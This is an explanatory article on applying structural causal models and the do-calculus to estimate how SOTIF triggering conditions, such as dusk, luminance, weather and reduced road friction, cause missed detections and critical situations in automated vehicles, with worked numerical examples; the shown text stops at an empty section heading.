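# Structural causal models and do-calculus for estimating the effect of triggering conditions on automated vehicle failures

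## Triggering conditions and the language of causal models

A triggering condition is a feature of a driving scenario, such as glare, heavy rain or a cyclist half hidden by a parked van, that sets off hazardous behaviour in a vehicle even though none of its parts has failed. The term comes from the standard ISO 21448. It applies to driver assistance and to automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated limits (SAE International levels 3 to 5). Researchers have estimated how much a given condition contributes to failures using structural causal models and the do-calculus, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, mainly in the 1990s, for reasoning about cause and effect.

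Suppose a test vehicle that relies on a single forward camera is driving through a town at dusk. The perception software does not detect a cyclist crossing ahead until the bicycle is 15 metres away, and the vehicle then brakes hard. The camera, software and brakes all work as designed, and dusk is within the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to operate. An engineer reviewing the recording asks whether the low light caused the late detection.

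The question can be about this one cyclist on this one evening, or about dusk in general, that is, how many fewer cyclists the software would miss if the light were better. The two answers can differ, and the recording alone is not enough to determine either. Both also depend on what counts as a miss. A single image without a detection (a false negative) usually does no harm, because the next image follows within a fraction of a second. The engineer therefore counts a cyclist as missed when the software does not report the cyclist before the bicycle is closer than 20 metres.

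### From insufficiency to harm

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or flaw in the requirements, such as the lack of a requirement to detect unlit cyclists below a certain brightness. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a detector's poor performance on low-contrast shapes. Both types are present in the design from the start. A separate functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and software bugs. It addresses departures from the intended function, on the assumption that the function itself is safe.

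ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction which contributes to hazardous behaviour. The definition also covers failures to catch foreseeable misuse, such as a driver assistance system that does not notice a sleeping driver. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the perception. Several conditions can also build up gradually and trigger the behaviour together. ISO calls a condition a *potential* triggering condition until someone has established that it can initiate the reaction, so dusk remains a potential triggering condition until the engineer has an answer.

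The June 2022 edition is the first full edition of the standard and is still current, but ISO is revising it. The work began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. ISO's entry for the new project, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, lists 3 July 2026 as the date when study of a working draft began. The scope statement is so far the same as in 2022.

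ISO joins its terms in a cause-and-effect model, which runs as follows for the cyclist.

| Link in the chain | Dusk example |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The detector does poorly on low-contrast cyclists |
| Triggering condition | The light fades |
| Hazardous behaviour | The vehicle holds its speed when it should slow down |
| Hazard | A potential collision |
| Hazardous event | The vehicle holds its speed while a cyclist crosses its lane |
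| Harm | Nobody brakes or swerves in time, and the vehicle hits the cyclist |

Between the second and third rows, the standard has an intermediate step for single components. The camera software delivers an object list without the cyclist, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. This contributes to the behaviour of the whole vehicle, either alone or together with the shortcomings of other components. In *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, a lecture from the German Aerospace Center, Neurohr (2023) also distinguishes the underlying insufficiency, which exists at design time, from everything after it, which happens at run time.

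ISO uses "hazardous behaviour" throughout without defining it, as Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*. They propose defining it as a concrete action of the vehicle that unfolds over time, that an outsider can perceive as motion, and that entails at least one hazard. They also stress that the people and objects at risk enter the description only with the hazardous event. A vehicle that fails to slow down therefore poses a hazard in ISO's sense whether or not anyone is in its path. This is useful for measurement because engineers can study the behaviour even when no one is at risk.

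### What the chain leaves out

The standard requires developers to identify and evaluate potential triggering conditions. Neurohr observes that experts can do this qualitatively along the chain, but run into problems when they try to attach probabilities to it.

In the dusk case, each link in the chain represents something that can happen, such as fading light and a weak detector together producing a missed cyclist. Measuring the size of dusk's effect, however, requires comparing how often the software misses cyclists at dusk with how often it would miss the same cyclists in good light, and the chain has no place for the second figure. The chain is also a single line of events, whereas in November dusk coincides with the evening rush hour, when queues of cars hide cyclists from the camera. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the software missed 40 of 1,000 cyclists at dusk and 10 of 1,000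 at midday. Some of the gap of 3 percentage points may be due to the light and some to the queues, and the chain offers no way to separate the two.

Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, contrast two scenarios for a cruise-control function whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. In the first, the triggering condition is absent and the function works as intended. In the second, a slower vehicle is ahead on a curved road. The radar detects it late, the function brakes late, and a rear-end collision follows. The contrast makes it plausible that the condition can affect whether a collision occurs, but two constructed scenarios cannot show how often it does so on real roads or how many collisions would remain without it.

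### Criticality metrics

The outcome also needs a numerical measure. Crashes are rare, and a test fleet may collect hundreds of late detections without one, so researchers measure how dangerous a situation became. Neurohr defines criticality as the combined risk of everyone involved if the traffic situation continues. A criticality metric is a function that assigns a number to some aspect of that risk, either for a traffic scene (a snapshot) or for a whole scenario as it develops over time.

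Time to collision, a familiar measure, is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it closes. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a patch of road and the next one reaching it. The most convenient measure for the dusk example is required longitudinal acceleration, which is the braking a vehicle needs to avoid hitting what is in front of it. If the cyclist is treated as a stationary obstacle and reaction time is ignored, a vehicle at speed *v* with distance *d* left must decelerate at *v*²/(2*d*). At 50 km/h, a vehicle that detects the cyclist 30 metres away must brake at 3.2 m/s², and one that detects the cyclist 15 metres away must brake at 6.4 m/s². Conrad and Schildbach allow the highway planner in their study a maximum of 10 m/s². At that limit, the vehicle needs just under 10 metres to stop and hits the cyclist if it has less.

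A metric such as required braking captures near misses that crash statistics omit, so each test drive yields far more information. However, it measures only part of the danger, since its value is the same for a cyclist and a cardboard box. A higher average also does not always mean more crashes. A condition that raises the typical value from 2 to 3 m/s² may cause none, while one that barely changes the average but pushes a few encounters beyond 10 m/s² will cause several. An estimated effect on the metric is therefore an effect on crashes only to the extent that the metric tracks crashes.

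### Causal graphs and structural causal models

Neurohr treats the triggering condition as a variable with two values, present or absent, and makes the criticality metric the final node in a causal graph. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) justify this approach in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* by arguing that an analysis based only on associations may lead to spurious conclusions about what makes a scenario critical.

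A causal graph consists of variables and arrows. An arrow from one variable to another marks a possible direct influence, and no sequence of arrows may lead back to its starting point. For the cyclist, the engineer might draw:

- hour → light → contrast → missed cyclist → required braking
- hour → traffic → missed cyclist

The time of day affects both light levels and traffic density. Light levels affect the detector by changing the contrast of the camera image, and dense traffic affects it by hiding cyclists.

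Drawing an arrow assumes very little, because the influence may turn out to be zero. Koopmann and colleagues emphasise that the causal information is in the missing arrows. This graph has no arrow from traffic to required braking, so the engineer has assumed that traffic affects required braking only through missed cyclists. That is doubtful, since queues also slow the vehicle down, and a slower vehicle needs less braking. Anyone who takes this objection seriously has to add the arrow. Much of the practical value of a graph is that colleagues can see which arrows are missing and dispute those assumptions.

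A structural causal model (SCM) adds an equation for each variable. The equation computes the variable from its parents, meaning the variables with arrows into it, and from a term *U* that stands for everything the graph omits:

- light = *f*₁(hour, *U*₁)
- traffic = *f*₂(hour, *U*₂)
- contrast = *f*₃(light, *U*₃)
- missed cyclist = *f*₄(contrast, traffic, *U*₄)
- required braking = *f*₅(missed cyclist, *U*₅)

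Here *U*₁ might include street lamps and the season, *U*₃ dirt on the lens, *U*₄ the cyclist's dark coat and *U*₅ the vehicle's speed. The hour has no parents, so only an unmodelled influence determines it. Given values for all the *U* terms, the equations determine every other variable, so the model's only randomness comes from the probability distribution over the *U* terms.

In the definition that Koopmann and colleagues use, the unmodelled influences must be independent of each other. Thick cloud can violate this condition. It belongs to *U*₁ because it darkens the street, and to *U*₃ because it brings rain that blurs the image, so the two terms become dependent. The engineer must then either add weather to the graph or mark the dependence, usually with a dashed double-headed arrow. If the terms are independent, each variable is independent of everything that is not among its effects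 once its parents are known. The engineer can test this by checking whether the hour still helps predict misses among encounters with equal contrast and equal traffic. If it does, the graph lacks a cause.

A causal Bayesian network has the same graph as a structural causal model but requires less detail. It replaces each equation with a table of conditional probabilities, such as the chance of failing to detect a cyclist at each combination of contrast and traffic. Engineers can estimate these tables from counts, which makes the networks popular in applied work.

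### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Three positions in a graph decide which comparisons the engineer can trust.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. The hour is one: it brings on the dusk and it fills the streets. When the engineer compares dusk with midday, the count of missed cyclists therefore reflects light and traffic at once. A fairer comparison keeps the hour the same. At 17:40 the sun has set in November and is still well up in June, so if the rush hour is much alike in the two months, the difference in misses comes closer to the effect of light. (Back-door adjustment is the general form of this remedy.)

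Image contrast is a mediator, a variable on the causal path between two others, here the light and the detector's misses. An engineer estimating the total effect of the light should not hold contrast fixed. The light causes misses by lowering contrast, so among images of equal contrast it would appear harmless, even if it had caused the detector to miss many cyclists. Holding a mediator fixed makes sense only for a narrower question, such as whether the light also affects detection in some other way.

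A collider is a common effect of two variables, and selecting data by its value can bias an estimate. Suppose a fleet stores only the test drives in which the safety driver took over. Drivers take over when the vehicle misses a cyclist, but they also take over more readily in poor light, out of caution. Takeover is therefore a collider of light and misses. In the stored drives, almost every midday takeover follows a miss, because drivers had little other reason to take over, whereas many takeovers at dusk were only precautionary. An engineer who had only these recordings would find a lower share of misses at dusk and might conclude that poor light helps the detector.

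A variable can be both a common cause and a common effect. In a five-variable graph that Neurohr uses to introduce the method, V3 influences both the condition X and the outcome Y, so the analyst has to control for it. But V3 is also a common effect of V1, which influences X, and V2, which influences Y. Controlling for V3 alone creates an association between V1 and V2 that introduces a new bias, so the analyst must also control for at least one of them. The rule of thumb that one should control for every recorded variable fails for the same reason, and the analyst has to use the arrows in the graph to decide which variables to include.

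### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three kinds, and each demands more knowledge than the one before.

Questions of association concern what we can infer about one variable from another. For example, what share of the cyclists it met in dim light did the vehicle miss? This share is written P(missed | dim) and can be calculated from a table of counts. In the invented numbers above, it is 4 per cent. This is enough for forecasting. A fleet operator can estimate how many misses to expect on November evenings without knowing whether light or traffic causes them, but has reason to find out before paying for an infrared camera.

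That purchase turns on a question of intervention: what share would the vehicle miss if someone set the light to dim, whatever the hour? Pearl writes P(missed | do(dim)). In the model, as Koopmann and colleagues describe it, the analyst deletes the equation for light, puts the fixed value "dim" wherever light appears in the other equations, and leaves the rest alone. On the graph this means erasing every arrow into light:

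- light (set to dim) → contrast → missed cyclist → required braking
- hour → traffic → missed cyclist

Intervening on light removes the arrow from hour to light. Dim light is then equally likely at noon and at midnight and is no longer associated with rush hour, so any remaining difference between do(dim) and do(bright) is due to light. In a causal Bayesian network, the joint probability of all variables is the product of each variable's probability conditional on its parents. The intervention do(dim) removes the factor P(light | hour), sets light to dim in the remaining factors, and leaves them otherwise unchanged.

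The estimated effect depends on which variable the analyst sets. Setting the hour to 17:40 leaves the arrows out of the hour in place, so it changes both light and traffic and yields their joint effect. An operator thinking of moving a delivery round to the early afternoon needs that joint effect, but the buyer of the infrared camera needs the effect of light alone.

Neurohr compares interventions to randomised controlled trials, in which the experimenter assigns the treatment at random so that nothing else can influence it. Engineers can similarly control the lighting in a simulator or on a test track, using a virtual sun or lamps. They cannot do this on public roads, so they have to compute the result of an intervention from ordinary recordings. Back-door adjustment and the three rules of the do-calculus allow this only if the graph is correct and the recordings contain the variables it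 requires.

Counterfactual questions concern a single case. The software missed this cyclist at 17:40 in this traffic; would it have missed the same cyclist if the street had been bright? The cyclist's coat, the dirt on the lens and the queue of cars must stay as they were that evening, and only the light may change. A causal Bayesian network generally cannot express this question, but an SCM can, because its *U* terms represent those details and the analyst can carry them over from the actual evening to the imagined one.

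Suppose the software misses 5 in 100 cyclists with the light set to dim and 5 in 100 with the light set to bright, so that light has no effect on average. The misses might be caused by low contrast in the dim street and by glare from a low sun in the bright one, in which case every cyclist missed at dusk would have been detected in daylight. Or the software might miss the same few riders in road-coloured coats in any light, in which case a brighter street would have helped none of them. Both cases give the same probability tables but have different equations. The engineer therefore needs the equations to answer for the cyclist at 17:40, and must assume how the detector would have behaved in light that this cyclist never rode through.

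## Brightness, weather and missed objects: a calculation from start to finish

The dusk example has a graph but no probability tables to go with it. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, supply a smaller example in which nearly every probability is filled in. A camera-based detector either detects an object or misses it. Luminance, the intensity of the light from the object, is low, medium or high, and the weather is sunny, rainy or snowy. The graph has three arrows:

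- weather → luminance → miss
- weather → miss

Weather is a confounder here because it changes the light and also affects detection in other ways, such as through drops on the lens. The probabilities are invented, but they determine the true effect exactly, so a reader can check every method against it by hand.

| Weather | Share of objects | Luminance low / medium / high | Missed at low / medium / high luminance |
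|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 60% | 5% / 40% / 55% | 4.0% / 3.5% / 4.0% |
| Rain | 30% | 20% / 60% / 20% | 7.5% / 7.0% / 8.0% |
| Snow | 10% | 60% / 30% / 10% | 11.0% / 9.0% / 10.5% |

### Seeing high luminance and setting it

An engineer with a log of such objects would probably begin with the bright ones. Their share of all objects is

P(high) = 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.33 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.40.

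The detector misses 4 per cent of the sunny ones, 8 per cent of the rainy ones and 10.5 per cent of the snowy ones, so the rate among objects with high luminance is

P(miss | high) = (0.33 × 0.04 + 0.06 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 0.105) / 0.40 = 0.01905 / 0.40 ≈ 0.0476.

The same sum gives 0.0237 / 0.45 ≈ 0.0527 for medium luminance and 0.0123 / 0.15 = 0.0820 for low. Adding the three numerators gives the overall rate:

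P(miss) = 0.0123 + 0.0237 + 0.01905 = 0.05505, or about 5.5 per cent.

Bright objects therefore have the lowest miss rate in the log, and it is lower than the overall rate.

For the intervention do(high), the analyst deletes the arrow from weather to luminance. Every object now has high luminance, and the weather keeps its usual shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent:

P(miss | do(high)) = 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.105 = 0.024 + 0.024 + 0.0105 = 0.0585.

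The rate of 5.85 per cent is now higher than the overall rate. Repeating the calculation for the other two levels reverses the ranking.

| Luminance | Missed when the level is observed | Missed when the level is set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

The two columns use the same miss rates and differ only in how they weight the weather. Among objects observed at high luminance, 82.5 per cent are in sunshine and only 2.5 per cent in snow, so the figure of 4.76 per cent is low mostly because detection is easier on sunny days. Within each kind of weather, the miss rate is higher at high luminance than at medium, by 0.5 percentage points in sun, 1 point in rain and 1.5 points in snow. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total.

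Association also doesn't show which variable affects the other. Among missed objects, the share with high luminance is 0.01905 / 0.05505, or about 35 per cent, compared with 40 per cent among all objects, so a miss is evidence about the light. But forcing the detector to miss would not change the light, and the share would stay at 40 per cent. Gansch and colleagues make the same point with a graph of two variables, luminance and detection. The correlation between them is compatible with an arrow in either direction, and only an intervention can distinguish the two.

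### The size of the effect

The average causal effect (ACE) is the difference between the expected outcomes under two interventions, and the relative causal effect (RCE) is their ratio. Both were originally defined for conditions that are either present or absent. For conditions with several levels, Gansch and colleagues choose a reference level that represents nominal conditions and compare each of the others with it:

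- ACE = P(miss | do(*x*)) − P(miss | do(reference))
- RCE = P(miss | do(*x*)) / P(miss | do(reference))

With medium luminance as the reference, high luminance has an ACE of 5.85 − 5.10 = 0.75 percentage points and an RCE of 5.85 / 5.10 ≈ 1.15. Raising luminance from medium to high therefore causes 75 extra misses per 10,000 objects, an increase of about 15 per cent. The same comparison on the observed rates gives a difference of −0.50 percentage points and a ratio of 0.90, which would make high luminance appear to reduce misses.

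The ACE is an average over the weather, so its value depends on the climate. If 30 per cent of objects were in sun, 30 per cent in rain and 40 per cent in snow, the effect of high against medium luminance would be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.05 points. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) gives this reweighting as the simplest case of transferring a causal result from one population to another. It is valid if the two places differ only in their weather and the detector responds to each kind of weather in the same way in both.

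Even the sign of the effect of high luminance compared with low luminance depends on the climate. High luminance makes no difference in sun, adds 0.5 points in rain and removes 0.5 points in snow. With three times as much rain as snow, the total favours low luminance by 0.1 points, but it would favour high luminance in a region with more snow than rain.

Neither measure reflects how often a condition occurs. A condition with an RCE of 10 may matter little to a fleet that encounters it once a year. In this example, holding luminance at medium for every object would lower the overall miss rate from 5.5 to 5.1 per cent, the lowest rate achievable by changing luminance without regard to the weather.

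### Two brightness corrections

Gansch and colleagues use the example to design a safety measure, a step that changes the brightness of each image before the detector receives it. The graph gets a new variable between the light and the detector:

- weather → luminance → brightness → miss
- weather → miss

An engineer who trusts the observed rates will aim for high brightness. In the resulting design, bright images stay bright, 90 per cent of dark images stay dark, and the other 10 per cent become medium. The published table has no entry for medium images. If half of them become bright and half stay medium, the overall miss rate is 5.66 per cent, the figure Gansch and colleagues report.

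The design based on interventions targets medium brightness. It treats dark images in the same way, leaves medium images alone and turns 40 per cent of bright images into medium ones. In sunshine, for example, 5 per cent of images start out dark, 40 per cent medium and 55 per cent bright. After the correction, the shares are 4.5, 62.5 and 33 per cent, so the miss rate is 0.045 × 4.0 + 0.625 × 3.5 + 0.33 × 4.0 ≈ 3.69 per cent.

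| Correction | Sun | Rain | Snow | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80% | 7.30% | 10.35% | 5.5% |
| Towards high brightness | 3.90% | 7.59% | 10.46% | 5.66% |
| Towards medium brightness | 3.69% | 7.21% | 10.17% | 5.39% |

In all three kinds of weather, the first correction makes detection worse and the second makes it better. The gains are small because 40 per cent of the objects had high luminance to begin with and the second correction converts fewer than half of these.

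Gansch and colleagues use the same miss rates for brightness as for luminance, so both results depend on the assumption that an image brightened by software is equivalent to one taken in stronger light. In a real camera, brightening a dark image also amplifies its noise, so the engineer would have to measure the detector's performance on corrected images before relying on the 5.39 per cent figure.

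### Choosing what to adjust for

With three variables, it is easy to see that the analyst has to account for the weather. Larger graphs need a general test, and analysts use d-separation (the *d* stands for "directional").

A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables *S* blocks a path if either of the following holds:

- The path contains a chain *a* → *b* → *c* or a fork *a* ← *b* → *c*, and the middle variable *b* is in *S*.
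- The path contains a collider *a* → *b* ← *c*, and neither *b* nor anything that *b* affects, directly or indirectly, is in *S*.

If *S* blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given *S* in every distribution the graph can produce. In the dusk graph, contrast and traffic together d-separate the hour from the missed cyclist. The engineer's test of that graph is based on the resulting independence.

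A back-door path runs from the condition *X* to the outcome *Y* and begins with an arrow into *X*. Such a path can carry an association that *X* does not cause. A set of variables *Z* meets the back-door criterion if

1. *X* affects no member of *Z*, and
2. *Z* blocks every back-door path from *X* to *Y*.

A set that meets the criterion is an adjustment set. The only back-door path in the luminance example is luminance ← weather → miss. Weather is the middle of a fork on that path, and luminance does not affect the weather, so weather alone is an adjustment set. The analyst can then use the adjustment formula,

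P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *z*) P(*z*), summed over the values of *z*.

By comparison, the observed rate is

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *z*) P(*z* | *x*).

The second formula weights each kind of weather by its share among bright objects, while the first uses its share among all objects. This accounts for the whole difference between 4.76 and 5.85 per cent.

### The three rules

The back-door criterion covers many graphs but not all. Pearl's do-calculus is more general. Each of its three rules lets the analyst rewrite an expression if a d-separation holds in a suitably altered graph. In the rules, *X*, *Y*, *Z* and *W* are disjoint sets of variables, and *X* and *W* can be empty.

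- Rule 1, adding or dropping an observation: P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*, *w*) = P(*y* | do(*x*), *w*) if *X* and *W* together d-separate *Y* from *Z* in the graph without the arrows into *X*.
- Rule 2, exchanging an action for an observation: P(*y* | do(*x*), do(*z*), *w*) = P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*, *w*) if *X* and *W* together d-separate *Y* from *Z* in the graph without the arrows into *X* and without the arrows out of *Z*.
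- Rule 3, adding or dropping an action: P(*y* | do(*x*), do(*z*), *w*) = P(*y* | do(*x*), *w*) if *X* and *W* together d-separate *Y* from *Z* in the graph without the arrows into *X* and without the arrows into *Z*(*W*). Here *Z*(*W*) means those members of *Z* that are not ancestors of any member of *W* once the arrows into *X* are gone.

Rule 1 applies ordinary conditional independence after an intervention. Once someone sets the light to dim in the dusk graph, the hour can affect detection of the cyclist only through traffic, so P(missed | do(dim), hour, traffic) equals P(missed | do(dim), traffic).

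The test in rule 2 removes the arrows out of *Z*, which removes any effect of *Z* on *Y*. Any remaining association between them must come from confounding. If none remains, observing *Z* at a value and setting it to that value give the same prediction. Rule 3 removes the arrows into *Z*, as an intervention would, and checks whether *Z* is still connected to *Y*. The restriction to *Z*(*W*) is necessary because *W* may contain an effect of *Z*, and observing an effect of a collider opens the path through that collider.

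Rules 2 and 3 are enough to derive the adjustment formula for the luminance graph. Ordinary probability theory first splits the unknown quantity by weather:

P(miss | do(high)) = Σ P(miss | do(high), weather) P(weather | do(high)).

Two factors still contain an intervention. For the first, P(miss | do(high), weather), the analyst tries rule 2, with luminance as *Z*, weather as *W* and *X* empty. Removing the arrow out of luminance leaves only one path between luminance and miss, luminance ← weather → miss, and conditioning on weather blocks it. The rule therefore applies, and the factor becomes P(miss | high, weather).

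The second factor calls for rule 3, now with weather as *Y*, luminance as *Z* and *W* empty. Without the arrow into luminance, the graph is luminance → miss ← weather. Miss is a collider that nobody has conditioned on, so luminance and weather are d-separated and P(weather | do(high)) becomes P(weather). Setting the light does not change the weather. The result is

P(miss | do(high)) = Σ P(miss | high, weather) P(weather),

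which is the sum that produced 5.85 per cent. The derivation also shows where the naive reading goes wrong. Replacing do(high) by high at the outset, before splitting by weather, would also be a use of rule 2, but with nothing to block the path through weather the condition fails.

### What completeness guarantees

A causal quantity is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the observed variables determine it uniquely. In Pearl's definition, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and have the same observed distribution must also give the same value for the quantity, even if their equations differ.

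Pearl conjectured that the three rules are enough to find every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, confirmed this with a proof that first appeared in 2006, and Ilya Shpitser and Pearl reached the same result independently. An effect is therefore identifiable only if the rules and ordinary probability steps can turn it into an expression without interventions. If they can't, more data on the same variables will not help. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, extended the result to effects within a subgroup, such as P(miss | do(high), snow). They also recall that every effect is identifiable when the graph has no hidden common causes, so the derivation above was bound to succeed.

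Engineers do not have to search for the sequence themselves, because Huang and Valtorta give an algorithm that returns either a formula or a report of failure. The algorithm fails exactly when the causal graph contains a hedge, a structure in which hidden common causes link the variable that the analyst sets to variables on its way to the outcome. In *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, Shpitser (2023) found a counterexample to an earlier statement of the hedge criterion and gave corrected versions. The counterexample does not affect the identification algorithm itself.

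The guarantee holds only if the graph is correct. If the engineer left out an arrow, the rules will still yield a formula, but it may be wrong. The definition that Huang and Valtorta use also requires every combination of observed values to have a nonzero probability. If snow and high luminance never coincided, P(miss | high, snow) would be undefined and the sum could not be calculated.

Rare combinations make the estimate imprecise well before that point. In a log of 10,000 objects, only about 100 would combine snow with high luminance, and the detector would miss 10 or 11 of them. The snow term depends on those few misses, and its weight rises from a fortieth among the bright objects in the log to a tenth under do(high). The effect is identifiable, but with 10,000 objects the estimated ACE of 0.75 points would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, too large to distinguish the effect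 from zero. With 100,000 objects, the standard error would fall to about 0.2 points.

### If nobody recorded the weather

Suppose the log contains luminance and misses but not weather. The analyst can then no longer block the back-door path through weather. The rules of do-calculus can't identify the effect either, and a second model shows why no other method could do so from the same information.

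This second model fits the same graph, but the arrows out of weather have zero influence. Luminance is low, medium and high for 15, 45 and 40 per cent of objects, and the detector misses 8.20, 5.27 and 4.76 per cent of them respectively. The model produces exactly the same log of luminance and misses as the original tables, so that log cannot be used to choose between the two models. However, P(miss | do(high)) is 4.76 per cent in this model and 5.85 per cent in the original.

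Without further assumptions, the range consistent with the log is even wider. Forty per cent of the objects had high luminance, and the detector's misses among them amount to 1.9 per cent of all objects. The log doesn't show how the detector would have done on the other 60 per cent at high luminance, so P(miss | do(high)) could be anywhere between 1.9 and 61.9 per cent. Sensitivity analysis narrows this range by using explicit assumptions about how strongly a hidden cause could act.

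The other remedy is to measure another variable. *What Should We Measure Next?* (Väänänen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies which additional variable would make an effect identifiable, considering one arrow or one hidden common cause at a time. When a condition and an outcome share a hidden common cause, the paper's two options are to measure that cause and use back-door adjustment, or to measure a mediator and use front-door adjustment. Some graphs allow neither option. For example, if luminance affected detection through both contrast and exposure time, and each of these shared a separate hidden cause with luminance, measuring only one more common cause or mediator would not be enough.

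Adjusting for another variable in place of weather may sometimes be enough. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, used expert knowledge to draw a graph in which weather changes road condition and scene illumination, which in turn affect the rate of missed objects. If weather affects the detector only through these two variables, the back-door path is illumination ← weather → road condition → miss, and adjusting for road condition blocks it. The graph by Gansch and colleagues has a direct arrow from weather to detection, so adjusting for wet roads would remove only part of the confounding.

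### Front-door adjustment

Front-door adjustment leaves the common cause unmeasured and uses a variable on the way from the condition to the outcome. Image contrast is the obvious candidate in the camera example. It would have to meet three conditions:

1. Luminance affects detection only through contrast.
2. No back-door path from luminance to contrast is open.
3. Luminance blocks every back-door path from contrast to detection.

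The graph would then be

- weather → luminance → contrast → miss
- weather → miss

with the second line standing for something that leaves contrast alone, such as pedestrians under umbrellas, whose outlines the detector does not recognise.

The method estimates the effect in two steps and combines them. The first step is the effect of luminance on contrast, which the analyst can read directly from the log because nothing confounds it. (The path luminance ← weather → miss ← contrast is closed at the collider.) The second is the effect of contrast on misses. This has a back-door path, contrast ← luminance ← weather → miss, but luminance is in the log and adjusting for it blocks the path. The front-door formula joins the two, with *m* for the mediator and *x*′ running over all values of the condition:

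P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σₘ P(*m* | *x*) Σₓ′ P(*y* | *x*′, *m*) P(*x*′).

An invented example, separate from the tables above, shows that this works. Half of all objects appear in wet weather. Light is either dim or bright, and it is dim for 80 per cent of objects in wet weather and 20 per cent in dry weather. Contrast is poor for 50 per cent of dim objects and 10 per cent of bright ones. The detector misses 2 per cent of objects in dry weather with good contrast. Poor contrast adds 8 percentage points to that rate, and wet weather adds 10. Dim light makes poor contrast 40 percentage points more common, so its true effect is to raise the miss rate by 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 percentage points.

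The analyst has no weather record and sees miss rates of 14 per cent in dim light and 4.8 per cent in bright light, a gap of 9.2 points. Splitting the log by contrast level gives the following rates.

| Contrast | Missed in dim light | Missed in bright light | Average, with half of all objects in dim light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 18% | 12% | 15% |
| Good | 10% | 4% | 7% |

Poor contrast raises the miss rate by 15 − 7 = 8 percentage points, and dim light makes poor contrast 40 percentage points more common. Multiplying the two gives 3.2 percentage points, which is the true effect of dim light on the miss rate. The analyst can calculate this without knowing which objects were in wet weather.

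Real rain and snow also degrade the image directly, by wetting the lens and scattering light. This adds an arrow from weather to contrast, which makes both steps fail. The comparison in the first step is confounded because weather is now a common cause of luminance and contrast. Weather also confounds the relationship between contrast and misses through a path that does not include luminance, so adjusting for luminance no longer removes the confounding in the second step.

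The error can be large. Suppose instead that contrast is poor for 10 per cent of objects in bright, dry conditions, and that dim light adds 20 percentage points and wet weather adds 40. The true effect of dim light on misses is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points. The front-door formula gives 5.1 points because it overstates both the effect of light on contrast (44 points instead of 20) and the effect of contrast on misses (about 11.5 points instead of 8).

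Bad weather impairs cameras largely by degrading the image, so contrast is unlikely to qualify as a front-door variable for a real detector. Recording the weather itself, with a rain sensor or from a weather service, is more promising.

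## Reduced road friction: turning a hazard into a causal question

In the luminance example, someone had already decided what counted as low, medium and high. A development project usually starts with something vaguer, such as "slippery roads are dangerous". Koopmann and colleagues describe how to turn such a hazard into a question that the do-calculus can answer. They released their framework as a preprint in 2022 and published it in *IEEE Access* in March 2025. The main example in both versions is reduced friction between tyre and road.

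The coefficient of friction is the largest horizontal force a tyre can transmit, divided by the load on the tyre. It is around 0.8 or more on dry asphalt and around 0.1 on ice. Koopmann and colleagues count friction as reduced when the coefficient is 0.4 or less. On a level road, the maximum deceleration is the coefficient times gravitational acceleration, which at this threshold is 0.4 × 9.81 ≈ 3.9 m/s². The vehicle in the dusk example can brake hard enough if it detects the cyclist 30 metres away, which requires 3.2 m/s², but not if it detects the cyclist at 15 metres, which requires 6.4 m/s².

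The framework is part of a larger procedure that Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues proposed in *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. That procedure produces a manageable list of the dangers in an operating area for a whole class of automated vehicles, so its entries are broader than triggering conditions. A slippery road becomes a triggering condition in ISO's sense when it activates an insufficiency of a particular system, such as a planner that overestimates the road's grip.

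### Graph and context

Koopmann and colleagues define a causal relation as a causal graph together with a context. The graph has to meet three requirements:

- The condition is one value of a two-valued variable. For friction, the values are "reduced" and "not reduced".
- The criticality metric is a node without outgoing arrows, and higher values mean more danger.
- Every variable describes something that exists in the context, and the analyst can state its range and unit. A variable that resists this needs refining, or it joins the unmodelled influences.

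The context is a list of statements about the scenarios that the graph covers. In the friction example, the road has a curve or a junction and there are no roadworks. The automated vehicle is present, no other vehicle affects its behaviour, and the weather can be anything. Every probability in the analysis is implicitly conditional on these statements.

A narrow context keeps the graph small, but the results cover fewer situations. This context excludes the rear-end collision on an icy motorway, probably the first accident people associate with slippery roads. Adding a second vehicle is possible, but the two drivers would react to each other, and the arrows between them could form a loop.

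### When is rain heavy?

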